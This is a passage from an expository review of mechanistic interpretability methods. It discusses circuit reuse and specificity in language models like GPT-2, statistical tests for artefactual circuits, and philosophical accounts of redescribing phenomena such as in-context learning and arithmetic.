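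Circuits made of neurons were more specific, but so few neurons recurred across prompts that the consensus could miss the mechanism. Removing the consensus neurons for the indirect-object task left accuracy on it unchanged. The same happened in Gemma 2 2B with features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's activations using a few active units at a time. Removing the 256 consensus features left accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing each prompt's own highest-scoring features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000, but this removed several times as many features. Li and Subramani conclude that the consensus features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

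*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports more agreement. It compared the neurons used for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems, and found that the three sets overlapped most when the circuits were fairly small. Adding lower-ranked neurons reduced the overlap, so the three forms may share a small core of neurons even if they don't share most of the neurons in a larger circuit.

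Consistency alone is not evidence that a model has a mechanism for the task. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through training and found that reuse was highest in the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens, when the model was still near chance on addition and on all three sets of multiple-choice questions.

### One head, two descriptions

It is also unclear what to call a part that serves many tasks. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10) is one of the two negative name movers, which reduce the score in the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

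*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the same head on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages that approximates GPT-2's training data. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict "war" instead. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It requires earlier layers to predict a token that has already appeared in the text, but that token need not be a name.

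They found evidence for this in the head's weights. If the head attends to a token, it should lower that token's logit, and for 85 per cent of the vocabulary the attended token was among the ten that it lowered most. They also removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head removed)

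D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions, and "removed" means that the head's direct effect on the output is set to its average value. The result was 76.9 per cent.

How much of the head's effect copy suppression explains depends on the measure, as faithfulness does. It explained 82 per cent of the head's average effect on the training loss, but only 45 per cent when McDougall and colleagues counted the size of the change at every token, so that gains and losses could not cancel. In a stricter test, they calculated the head's attention using only the direction in the residual stream that encodes each predicted token. This recovered 25 per cent of the effect, or 61 per cent after they allowed for related words and adjusted the attention for each token. They don't claim to know exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

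Copy suppression explains the head's behaviour on indirect-object prompts. The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the prompt, so the head suppresses it. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's input from the name movers with values from prompts about three unrelated names, the head attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John". Copy suppression also helps explain why disabling the name movers did so little damage in the original study. When the name movers no longer predict "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation for the disabled name movers.

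### Which description predicts more?

"Negative name mover" and "copy suppression" both predict that head 10.7 will lower the logit of the right name on new indirect-object prompts of the usual kind. Only copy suppression also predicts what the head will do on text without names. When a random sequence of tokens repeats, induction heads predict the next token by copying, and head 10.7 should suppress those copies. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this. Of all the heads in GPT-2 small, head 10.7 scored highest both for suppressing these copies and for suppressing names.

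Testing the head on prompts where earlier layers favour the wrong name would distinguish the descriptions more clearly. A head that works against the right answer should still lower "Mary" on these prompts, whereas a head that suppresses whatever earlier layers are about to copy should lower "John" and so improve the score.

Heads with similar labels can also play different roles in different models. In GPT-2 Medium, the negative mover head that Merullo and colleagues found attends to the subject's name and makes the model less likely to output it. This head was the most important one for getting the answer right, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 small make the right answer less likely. Anyone who assumed that the head played the same role as those in the smaller model would have predicted the wrong effect.

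The general description is therefore the better guide to what head 10.7 will do on unfamiliar text, but it can't replace the circuit. To work out that the head lowers the score of "Mary", we also need to know that the name movers predict "Mary". A head's role in a task depends on both its general operation and the input it receives from other heads, so researchers should not infer the operation from the role on one set of prompts. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with neural reuse, where one brain area contributes to many abilities.

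A description of what a component does applies to the model at a particular stage of training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed fixed sets of heads in a small model as it learned to identify indirect objects. The heads that suppress in the trained model did not reliably help until step 6,000, well after other heads had begun to copy names.

Task circuits can also help predict a model's behavior, even if their parts have other uses. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found circuits on sums written in numerals and measured how strongly models used them on sums written in words. Accuracy was close to zero when a model barely used the numeral circuit, and higher but imperfect when it used the circuit heavily. Circuit use therefore predicted failure better than success, and only if the circuit came from problems the model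 could solve.

### When is it "the circuit for" a task?

Calling something "the circuit for task T" implies that T needs its parts. It also implies that removing the circuit harms T more than it harms other tasks, and more than removing other tasks' circuits harms T. The specificity gap measures only the second difference, as these hypothetical drops in accuracy show.

| Circuit removed | Fall on addition (points) | Fall on indirect objects (points) |
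|---|---|---|
| Addition | 60 | 60 |
| Indirect objects | 10 | 60 |

The gap for addition is 60 − 10 = 50 points, but this alone doesn't show that the addition circuit is specific to addition. Removing it harms performance on the indirect-object task just as much, perhaps because it contains the whole indirect-object circuit and more. Researchers need to report both comparisons, using ablations mild enough that accuracy could still fall further.

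The other tasks should include close relatives of T. A circuit might look specific to indirect objects when compared only with addition and science questions, yet also handle coloured objects. It would then be a mechanism for something broader, which Merullo and colleagues describe as selecting among competing alternatives in the context. Another useful test keeps the input fixed and changes the task. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) includes prompts that contain the same arithmetic expressions as its main task but don't require calculation. If the same circuit appeared for both, it would reflect the input rather than the calculation.

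A mechanism can be specific to a task without having parts of its own, because the same heads could work together differently on different tasks. Li and Subramani removed whole nodes, which cuts all their connections together, so they could not tell whether individual connections were specific to a task. Testing this would require cutting selected connections and measuring the effect on several tasks. In GPT-2 Medium, the path from the inhibition heads to the mover heads is a good candidate for such a test. The model relies on this path to identify indirect objects, but when Merullo and colleagues patched it on the coloured objects task, the score improved by 1 to 3 per cent.

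## How can a mechanism be told from an artefact of the prompts?

Cutting a path in a circuit is informative only if the circuit is not an artefact. It could be an artefact if the behaviour exists only on the prompts that researchers chose, or if the circuit depends on which prompts were sampled or on the search settings. The method could also return a plausible circuit for any network, including one that can't do the task.

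### Patterns that belong to the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning that the concept a neuron seems to encode can depend on the dataset used to study it. The researchers ran a large set of sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and read the ones that most activated a neuron in its final layer. These sentences had something in common, so the neuron seemed to encode a concept. On another dataset, the same neuron seemed to encode a different one. The researchers traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

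A neuron may respond to a mixture of features that has no simple name. In news reports, the sentences that activate it most might all be football results, while in recipes they might all be lists of quantities. Calling it a football neuron would not help predict which sentences in recipes activate it. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets to test what a neuron responds to. Much research has since moved from single neurons to circuits, where testing whether a circuit transfers between variants of a task serves the same purpose.

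A circuit can also fail on some prompts within one dataset without much effect on its average score. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures by finding the prompts on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. Two of the circuits come from GPT-2 small, one for indirect objects and one for predicting later years (the "greater-than" task). The third, the docstring circuit, comes from a four-layer model and predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's description. For each task, they paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 contrast prompts in every combination and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's. They repeated the test with the original studies' stricter pairing, which for indirect objects kept the place and the object the same in both prompts.

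| Circuit | Average divergence, any pairing | Worst divergence, any pairing | Average divergence, original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The free pairing is a harsh test. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it by arguing that changing the places and objects shouldn't matter, because the published account of the indirect-object circuit doesn't involve them. But the contrast prompt helps define what a circuit explains, and much of the 5.15 may come from a contrast that the circuit's discoverers never set out to explain. The failures under the original pairing are harder to dismiss. The worst one for indirect objects has a divergence of about 8.8, more than 15 standard deviations above the average. On the worst pairs, the model gives the right name, while the circuit confidently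 repeats the subject or takes a name from the contrast prompt.

Under the free pairing, the circuit failed worst on "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", where the model predicted "Tiffany" and the circuit predicted "them". The researchers noticed that many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that romantic contexts activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Six of the ten worst pairs fit this idea, but four of those six use the same sentence, and the remaining four of the ten involve a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the contrast prompt names only men, so gender could explain these failures as well as romance does. The researchers report further evidence for romance, but telling the two explanations apart would require varying romance and gender separately.

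The docstring failures are easier to explain. Seven of the ten worst pairs share one contrast prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit predicts "file" even though the original prompt doesn't contain it. The values substituted from the contrast prompt have added information, as substituted values did for the sports circuit that Miller and colleagues re-tested.

The greater-than circuit did best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. The divergence in those cases was high because the prompts leave few valid answers. Only five two-digit endings are later than 94. The contrast prompts use years ending in 01, which leave 98. If the model spread its probability evenly over those five endings and the circuit spread its probability evenly over all 98, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0. For a year ending in 50, it would be ln(98/49),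 or about 0.7.

Finding rare failures takes many prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,282 independent prompt pairs, one can be 95 per cent confident that the sample's 96th percentile is an upper bound on the true 95th percentile. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9 per cent confidence, requires 31,236 pairs. These guarantees cover only prompts that the templates can produce, and the indirect-object templates used just eight objects.

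The choice of measure also affects which prompts look worst. Faithfulness on single prompts is usually most extreme where the intact model's score barely changes, but Wu and colleagues found that the absolute gap between circuit and model tends to be larger where the score changes a lot. A search for the worst faithfulness would therefore often find prompts on which the circuit is only slightly wrong.

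### Circuits that change with the sample or the settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit is an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. Researchers want to know each edge's average effect over all the prompts that a task could include, but they can measure it on only some of them. They then keep the edges whose measured average is above a cut-off, so a small difference in that average can determine whether an edge appears in the circuit.

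An edge's effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise. Averaging should remove much of this variation. Even if the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 1,000 independent prompts leaves an uncertainty of about 3 per cent. Edges with large effects should then stay in the circuit, and most of the instability should come from edges near the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap measure treats all edges as equally important, and that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

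To measure how much whole circuits change, they used the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating uncertainty. It builds a new dataset of the same size by drawing prompts at random from the original and putting each one back, so some prompts appear several times and about 37 per cent don't appear at all. They built 100 such datasets and ran EAP-IG on each. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts. They averaged the results across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on the indirect-object, subject–verb agreement and greater-than tasks.

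| Change to the prompts | Average edge overlap (Jaccard index) | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling the existing prompts changes a circuit more than paraphrasing them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than the choice of edges is to sampling noise. A simpler explanation is that a bootstrap dataset contains fewer distinct prompts, which makes its averages noisier. The paraphrase figures also leave out subject–verb agreement, because its prompts were too simple to paraphrase. Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates with almost no shared edges on that task, so the paraphrase overlap of 0.799 doesn't contradict their result.

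Changing the discovery method's settings can affect the circuit more than changing the prompts. On greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EAP-IG returned 28 edges when it ablated with average values and summed each edge's scores. With values from contrast prompts instead, it returned 16 edges, and the reported overlap of 0.571 (16/28) implies that all 16 were among the 28. With contrast-prompt values and the median instead of the sum, it returned 10 edges. Three of these were among the 28, an overlap of 0.086. All three circuits disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the prompts, so the disagreement rate gave no reason to prefer one of them.

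The overlap between circuits was even lower, at 0.071, on indirect objects in the same model, but this result is less informative because the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. They had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. None of the averages in the table reaches 0.8. The threshold is an imperfect test for artefacts, because a network with redundant parts could fail it even though every circuit works, and a search that makes the same mistake every time would pass.

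Some of the instability comes from the search method and can be reduced. Wu and colleagues proved that when the output is the sum of several branches, their method, CEAP, always ranks the branches by how much patching each one changes the output. EAP-IG sometimes ranks them incorrectly. But better scoring can't remove the variation that Méloux and colleagues found in the exact effects.

### Explanations from random networks

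In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the task, because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for their number. If a researcher tests 10,000 spots at the usual 5 per cent level, about 500 will look significant by chance.

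*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. A dead salmon is a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, yet the full analysis still returns an explanation for it. The paper's example is a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it film reviews and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a label from a network's internal activations, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than guessing, even though the network had learned nothing.

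Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomized networks and compare the results. If B is the number of randomized networks, then

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With B = 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If three of them match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

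Much of the apparent evidence disappeared by this standard. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did better than chance, but none differed significantly from probes on the randomized copies. On parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers differed significantly. Random networks do well because the words themselves carry much of the information, and random layers preserve it.

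In a third experiment, researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept Pythia-160M's trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, and randomized only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and 38 per cent was still recoverable after the last random layer. The final trained layers did significantly better, so they do add something. Randomizing the embeddings too would have measured the contribution of the whole trained model rather than that of the layers.

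*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports no such experiment on circuits, though it cites an exhaustive study of small networks by Méloux and colleagues as finding incompatible explanations even in random ones. Circuits are hard to compare with those from a random language model because such a model can't do the task. Ablation therefore hardly changes its score, and calculating faithfulness means dividing by a number close to zero. A search would still rank the edges and return the top 5 per cent. A partly trained model, which the paper also suggests, may be more useful. Li and Subramani in effect ran this test on early versions of OLMo-2-1B, and found that the circuits were already consistent before the model could do most of the tasks.

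### Formal tests of a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five statistical tests of the usual claims about circuits. Each test has a null hypothesis, an assumption rejected only if the data would be very unlikely under it. The team applied the tests to four circuits found in trained models: indirect objects, greater-than, docstrings and induction (continuing a repeated sequence). They also applied the first three tests to two circuits that Tracr had compiled into networks, where the correct circuit is known.

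| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of outscoring the model | Null not rejected | Both compiled circuits |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the network's scores are unrelated to the intact model's | Null not rejected | Both compiled circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing 90 per cent of irrelevant edges would | Null not rejected for any edge | Both compiled circuits, induction, docstring |
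| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90 per cent of random circuits | Null rejected | All four from trained models, depending on the size of the random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random one at most 90 per cent of the time | Null rejected | Induction, indirect objects, greater-than; docstring only against random circuits that avoid its edges |

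The minimality test needs a baseline for how much the score changes when an irrelevant edge is removed, but nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues therefore added random paths to the circuit, assumed that these did nothing useful, and measured the change when they removed an edge from them. They then compared this with the change from removing an edge of the original circuit. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed the test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the first and 50 per cent from the second with little effect on faithfulness.

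The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scored 2 points above the model on half the prompts and 2 points below it on the rest would pass, while one that scored 0.01 below it on every prompt would fail. Either result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how closely the circuit matches the model.

In the first three tests, a circuit passes when the data fail to show a fault, so using fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The other two tests require evidence in the circuit's favour, but they are easier in another way, because they compare it with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with as many as 90 per cent of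 the model's edges, and the other two circuits were more faithful than random ones with 30 per cent. These circuits are clearly not arbitrary pieces of the network, even though none of them passed every test.

The necessity results also depended on the ablation method. On the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, patching the whole model with values from contrast prompts did less damage than patching the circuit alone. This may be because patching everything gives the model's output on the contrast prompt, while patching only part of the model mixes signals from two prompts. The difference disappeared when the researchers replaced the values with zeros instead.

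### Which test for which artefact?

Researchers can check whether a pattern exists only on the chosen prompts by trying several datasets and searching for the prompts on which it holds worst. They can also repeat the search on resampled prompts and with other reasonable settings to see whether the circuit depends on either. To find out whether the method would return something plausible for any network, they have to rerun the whole search on networks that lack the ability. The sufficiency test can't replace this check because it compares a circuit selected for its effects with random circuits, and the best of thousands of candidates will usually beat a typical one even in a network without the mechanism.

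A circuit that passed all these tests could still be one of several that work equally well, and other tasks could depend on it just as much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that the evidence allows rather than picking one arbitrarily. The circuit's label could also be wrong. For example, GPT-2 small might find indirect objects with a mechanism that picks the unrepeated item from any list. A circuit found on sentences about people could then pass every test on such sentences without the results showing that "indirect object identification" was too narrow a name.

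## What happens when the behaviour turns out to have been misdescribed?

When a circuit's label turns out to be wrong, as "indirect object identification" might be for the circuit in GPT-2 small, researchers can keep the circuit and revise their description of what it does in light of what they have learned. Philosophers of science call this recharacterization. Biologists do it often, and usually for good reasons. It is risky with circuits because Glennan's law ties every mechanism to a phenomenon, so a researcher whose circuit fails a test could always reply that it is the mechanism for some slightly different behaviour.

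### How scientists revise a phenomenon

Scientists who take a system apart to see how it works often find parts that don't fit the behaviour as they first described it, so they redescribe the behaviour. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson call this reconstituting the phenomenon in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, based its model of scientific discovery on reverse engineering. In one of their cases, early geneticists asked how genes determine visible traits such as eye colour. Later experiments linked genes to enzymes, and the question became how a gene controls the making of an enzyme.

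In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver listed ways scientists can get a phenomenon wrong. They may try to explain something that doesn't exist, lump two phenomena together, or split one into several. They may also describe a real phenomenon incompletely, for instance by studying it under only one set of conditions. A full description covers the conditions that produce the phenomenon and those that prevent it.

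Memory is the standard example of lumping. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. H.M. could no longer form memories of events, but he could still learn skills, such as tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. Craver concluded that the two kinds of memory have different mechanisms and that scientists had been wrong to treat them as one phenomenon.

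*Recharacterizing Scientific Phenomena* (Colaço, 2020) disputes the general rule behind this conclusion, that finding two mechanisms justifies splitting the phenomenon. A description of a phenomenon states what happens and under what conditions. Two mechanisms can start under the same conditions and produce the same result, so finding two doesn't make the description inaccurate. The discovery gives scientists a reason to suspend judgement and run more experiments on the phenomenon itself. They should revise the description only if the conditions or the results turn out to differ.

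Colaço's main case is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons. Terje Lømo first produced it in 1966 by rapidly stimulating cells in the hippocampus of anaesthetized rabbits. Researchers later saw similar effects elsewhere in the brain, some of which didn't depend on the receptor involved in the hippocampus. According to Colaço, they didn't split the phenomenon for that reason alone. They also compared what triggered each effect and how strong it was, and found that stimulation that produces one form can prevent another. Many then agreed that there were several phenomena. Researchers also found that the early and late phases of potentiation in the hippocampus differ chemically, but they still disagree about whether to treat these as separate phenomena.

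The case of H.M. also fits Colaço's account, since the surgery destroyed one ability and spared the other, which is a difference in behaviour. The philosopher Feest argues that experiments in the cognitive and behavioural sciences aim primarily to describe and explore phenomena rather than explain them.

By Colaço's standard, finding two circuits for one task, or sorting prompts into groups by the edges they use, is a reason to re-examine the model's behaviour but not yet to rename it. Re-examining it is easy, because researchers can run the model on thousands of new prompts. However, Colaço is mainly thinking of people who control a system by triggering or preventing a phenomenon. Interpretability researchers also hope to control models by editing their parts, and an edit could disable one mechanism but leave intact another that gives the same answers to every prompt. The difference would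 matter to these researchers, but they could report it as two mechanisms for one phenomenon.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to do better on later parts, without any change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, pointed out that researchers measured it in two ways. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains several worked examples of a task, and the score is the model's accuracy on a new example. The other measure uses ordinary text and asks how much easier the model finds later tokens than earlier ones. It relies on the loss, which is −ln p if the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next. Olsson and colleagues chose this measure because it is more general, and computed

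token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

where L₅₀ is the average loss on the 50th token of a text and L₅₀₀ the average loss on the 500th.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, measuring in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss early and late in a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Since *e*⁰·⁴ is about 1.5, the model was then giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early in it. Induction heads, which copy from earlier text, formed in the same period. Ordinary one-layer models can't form induction heads and never gained much in-context learning, but they did gain it when the researchers changed the architecture to allow this kind of copying. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the difference.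 For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the researchers claimed only that induction heads might be the main mechanism of in-context learning.

Other researchers came to cite induction heads as the mechanism of few-shot learning too. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with a rival, function vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples illustrate. To find these heads, they took prompts such as a list of words with their opposites and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over the unshuffled prompts:

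function vector score = p(right answer, with the replacement) − p(right answer, without it)

Researchers scored the attention heads in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, for induction and for function vectors. The induction score measured how strongly a head attended to the token that induction would copy in a repeated random sequence. They classed the top 2 per cent of heads on each score as induction heads and function vector heads respectively. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing many induction heads also removes function vector heads.

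Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed each kind of head while sparing the top 2 per cent of the other kind. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing heads at random. Removing function vector heads still reduced it greatly. In models with more than 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference.

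The two results differ in strength. The two kinds of head had more similar effects on the token-loss difference in larger models. The few-shot accuracy comparison also gives function vector heads an advantage, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot prompts but selected induction heads for where they attend. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

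Other evidence that there are two phenomena doesn't depend on sorting heads. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the token-loss difference stayed at about 0.4 after its early jump. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed, few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising throughout training. These are different sets of models, but this is the kind of evidence Colaço asks for, because the two measures themselves behave differently. The token-loss difference can stay constant while a model improves. If the losses on the 50th and 500th tokens fall from 3.0 and 2.6 to 2.5 and 2.1, the model has become much better at both, but the difference is still 0.4.

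Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later, but they saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that learning induction might help the model develop the more complex function vector mechanism. If so, "in-context learning" could be a reasonable name for what the model acquires early in training but a misleading one for what it does at the end.

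### From addition to a bag of heuristics

The word "addition" suggests a procedure that works for any two numbers, such as adding column by column and carrying. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in four models, including Llama-3 8B and 70B. Their prompts were short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number, including the answer, is one token. For each operation, they used 100 problems to find a circuit and another 100 to test it. The model answered all of these problems correctly. The circuit in Llama-3 8B contained a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers, and had an average faithfulness of 0.96.

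High faithfulness did not show how the circuit worked, so Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in the later MLP layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Many responded to simple patterns. For example, one became active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. An automated method matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to a pattern of this kind, which the researchers call a heuristic.

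Several crude heuristics can together pick out the exact answer to a subtraction problem, even if none of them subtracts. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one neuron raises the score of every number from 150 to 180, another raises numbers ending in 8, and a third raises numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two both raise 158, 168 and 178, and of these the third raises only 158.

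To test whether the model relied on these heuristics, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and generally fell less on other problems. In a second test, they used the numbers in each problem to predict which heuristics it needed. Disabling neurons for those heuristics reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons for other heuristics.

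This is good evidence about the mechanism, but it doesn't settle whether "addition" misdescribes the behaviour. A system can add correctly by unusual means, and on Colaço's account the means alone don't justify a new description. The model's errors are more relevant. Llama-3 8B gets some problems wrong even within this limited range of numbers, so "it can add" already overstated its ability. A better description would say which problems it gets wrong, but the heuristics help only a little in identifying them. When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones, the problems with wrong answers had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

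The new description also depends on human choices. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of heuristic themselves after looking at neurons and acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the model. They also warn that models might work differently if they read numbers one digit at a time, as Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 do.

### Does the phenomenon include the mistakes?

Nikankin and colleagues searched for their circuit only on problems that the model got right, so the behaviour they were explaining was correct arithmetic. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue that a circuit should explain all of a model's behaviour, including its errors. They tested whether circuits give the same wrong answers as the model. In their largest test on indirect objects, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. They ran four circuits on all 884 and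 on 10,000 of the remaining prompts, replacing everything outside each circuit with average values.

| Circuit found by | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand (the original 26 heads) | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep by training a switch on each one. All three automated methods were designed to match GPT-2 small's full predictions, and none was rewarded for right answers. Even so, their circuits usually gave the right name when the model gave the wrong one. An average over all prompts hardly shows this, because a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1 per cent of the prompts while reproducing none of its mistakes.

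A circuit will probably disagree with the model on some close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model chose by a similar margin. The original circuit agreed with the model on 94.9 per cent of these correct answers and 14.8 per cent of the errors, so close calls explain little of the gap. They explain more on multiple-choice science questions, where one Llama circuit matched 80 per cent of all the model's correct answers and 55 per cent of its errors, but only 47 per cent of the correct answers with margins similar to those of the errors. The failure is common but not universal, since a circuit for the docstring task reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

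Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the original circuit for indirect objects. They added 63 combinations of attention head and token position, and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on those 225 prompts, and fell from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent on the prompts the model got right. Similar random additions raised agreement on the errors to between 17 and 41 per cent. When the original circuit was instead biased towards the wrong name until it lost as many correct answers as the repaired one, agreement on the errors reached only 20 per cent.

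The added heads may explain why the model errs. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small prefers "Courtney" to the correct name, "Sara". Some of the added heads carry information about the object, in this case the bone, which changes how strongly the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name. The circuit reproduced the model's errors on 137 prompts only after it was repaired. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the object information with information about a snack, the repaired circuit gave the right name on 107 of those prompts. They don't know which property of the object matters. They also traced these effects only on newly reproduced errors, and about a quarter of the model's errors remain unexplained.

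The original circuit can still be a good account of how GPT-2 small finds the right name. But for Craver, a full description of a phenomenon includes the conditions that prevent it, and the choice of object seems to be one of them. Someone who wants to know when the model will fail needs the larger circuit, which is a mechanism for choosing between two names, rightly or wrongly.

### Revision or rescue?

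Researchers could use any of these redescriptions to excuse a circuit's failures. If a circuit is faithful on 600 of 1,000 prompts, they could call it the mechanism for the behaviour on those 600, and its score would become perfect without any new evidence. At the extreme, every subgraph is a faithful mechanism for whatever that subgraph outputs. A team could likewise redefine deception to match the circuit they had found. Glennan's law doesn't prevent this, since it requires only that researchers name a phenomenon.

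Researchers don't need to be forced by evidence every time they revise a description. *Reconstituting phenomena* describes how researchers adapt phenomena for pragmatic reasons, moving down to the parts of the original phenomenon or up to something more abstract. Replacing "arithmetic" with patterns in numbers is a move down. Replacing "indirect object identification" with selection among competing alternatives, as Merullo and colleagues suggested, is a move up. Either move may suit a researcher's purpose, but that doesn't affect whether the earlier claim was true. If researchers say that a circuit finds indirect objects and it fails on passive sentences, their claim is false. The claim that it finds them in active sentences is new and needs its own test.

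The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge changes made to save a theory from counterexamples. He called a change progressive if it predicted new facts and some of them proved true, and degenerating if it only accommodated known failures. A similar standard works for circuits. Researchers should describe the revised phenomenon in terms of prompts and answers alone, so that someone who has never seen the circuit could tell which new prompts it covers. "Active sentences with two names" meets this condition, unlike "prompts on which the circuit works". The new description should also yield a falsifiable prediction about new prompts or untried interventions.

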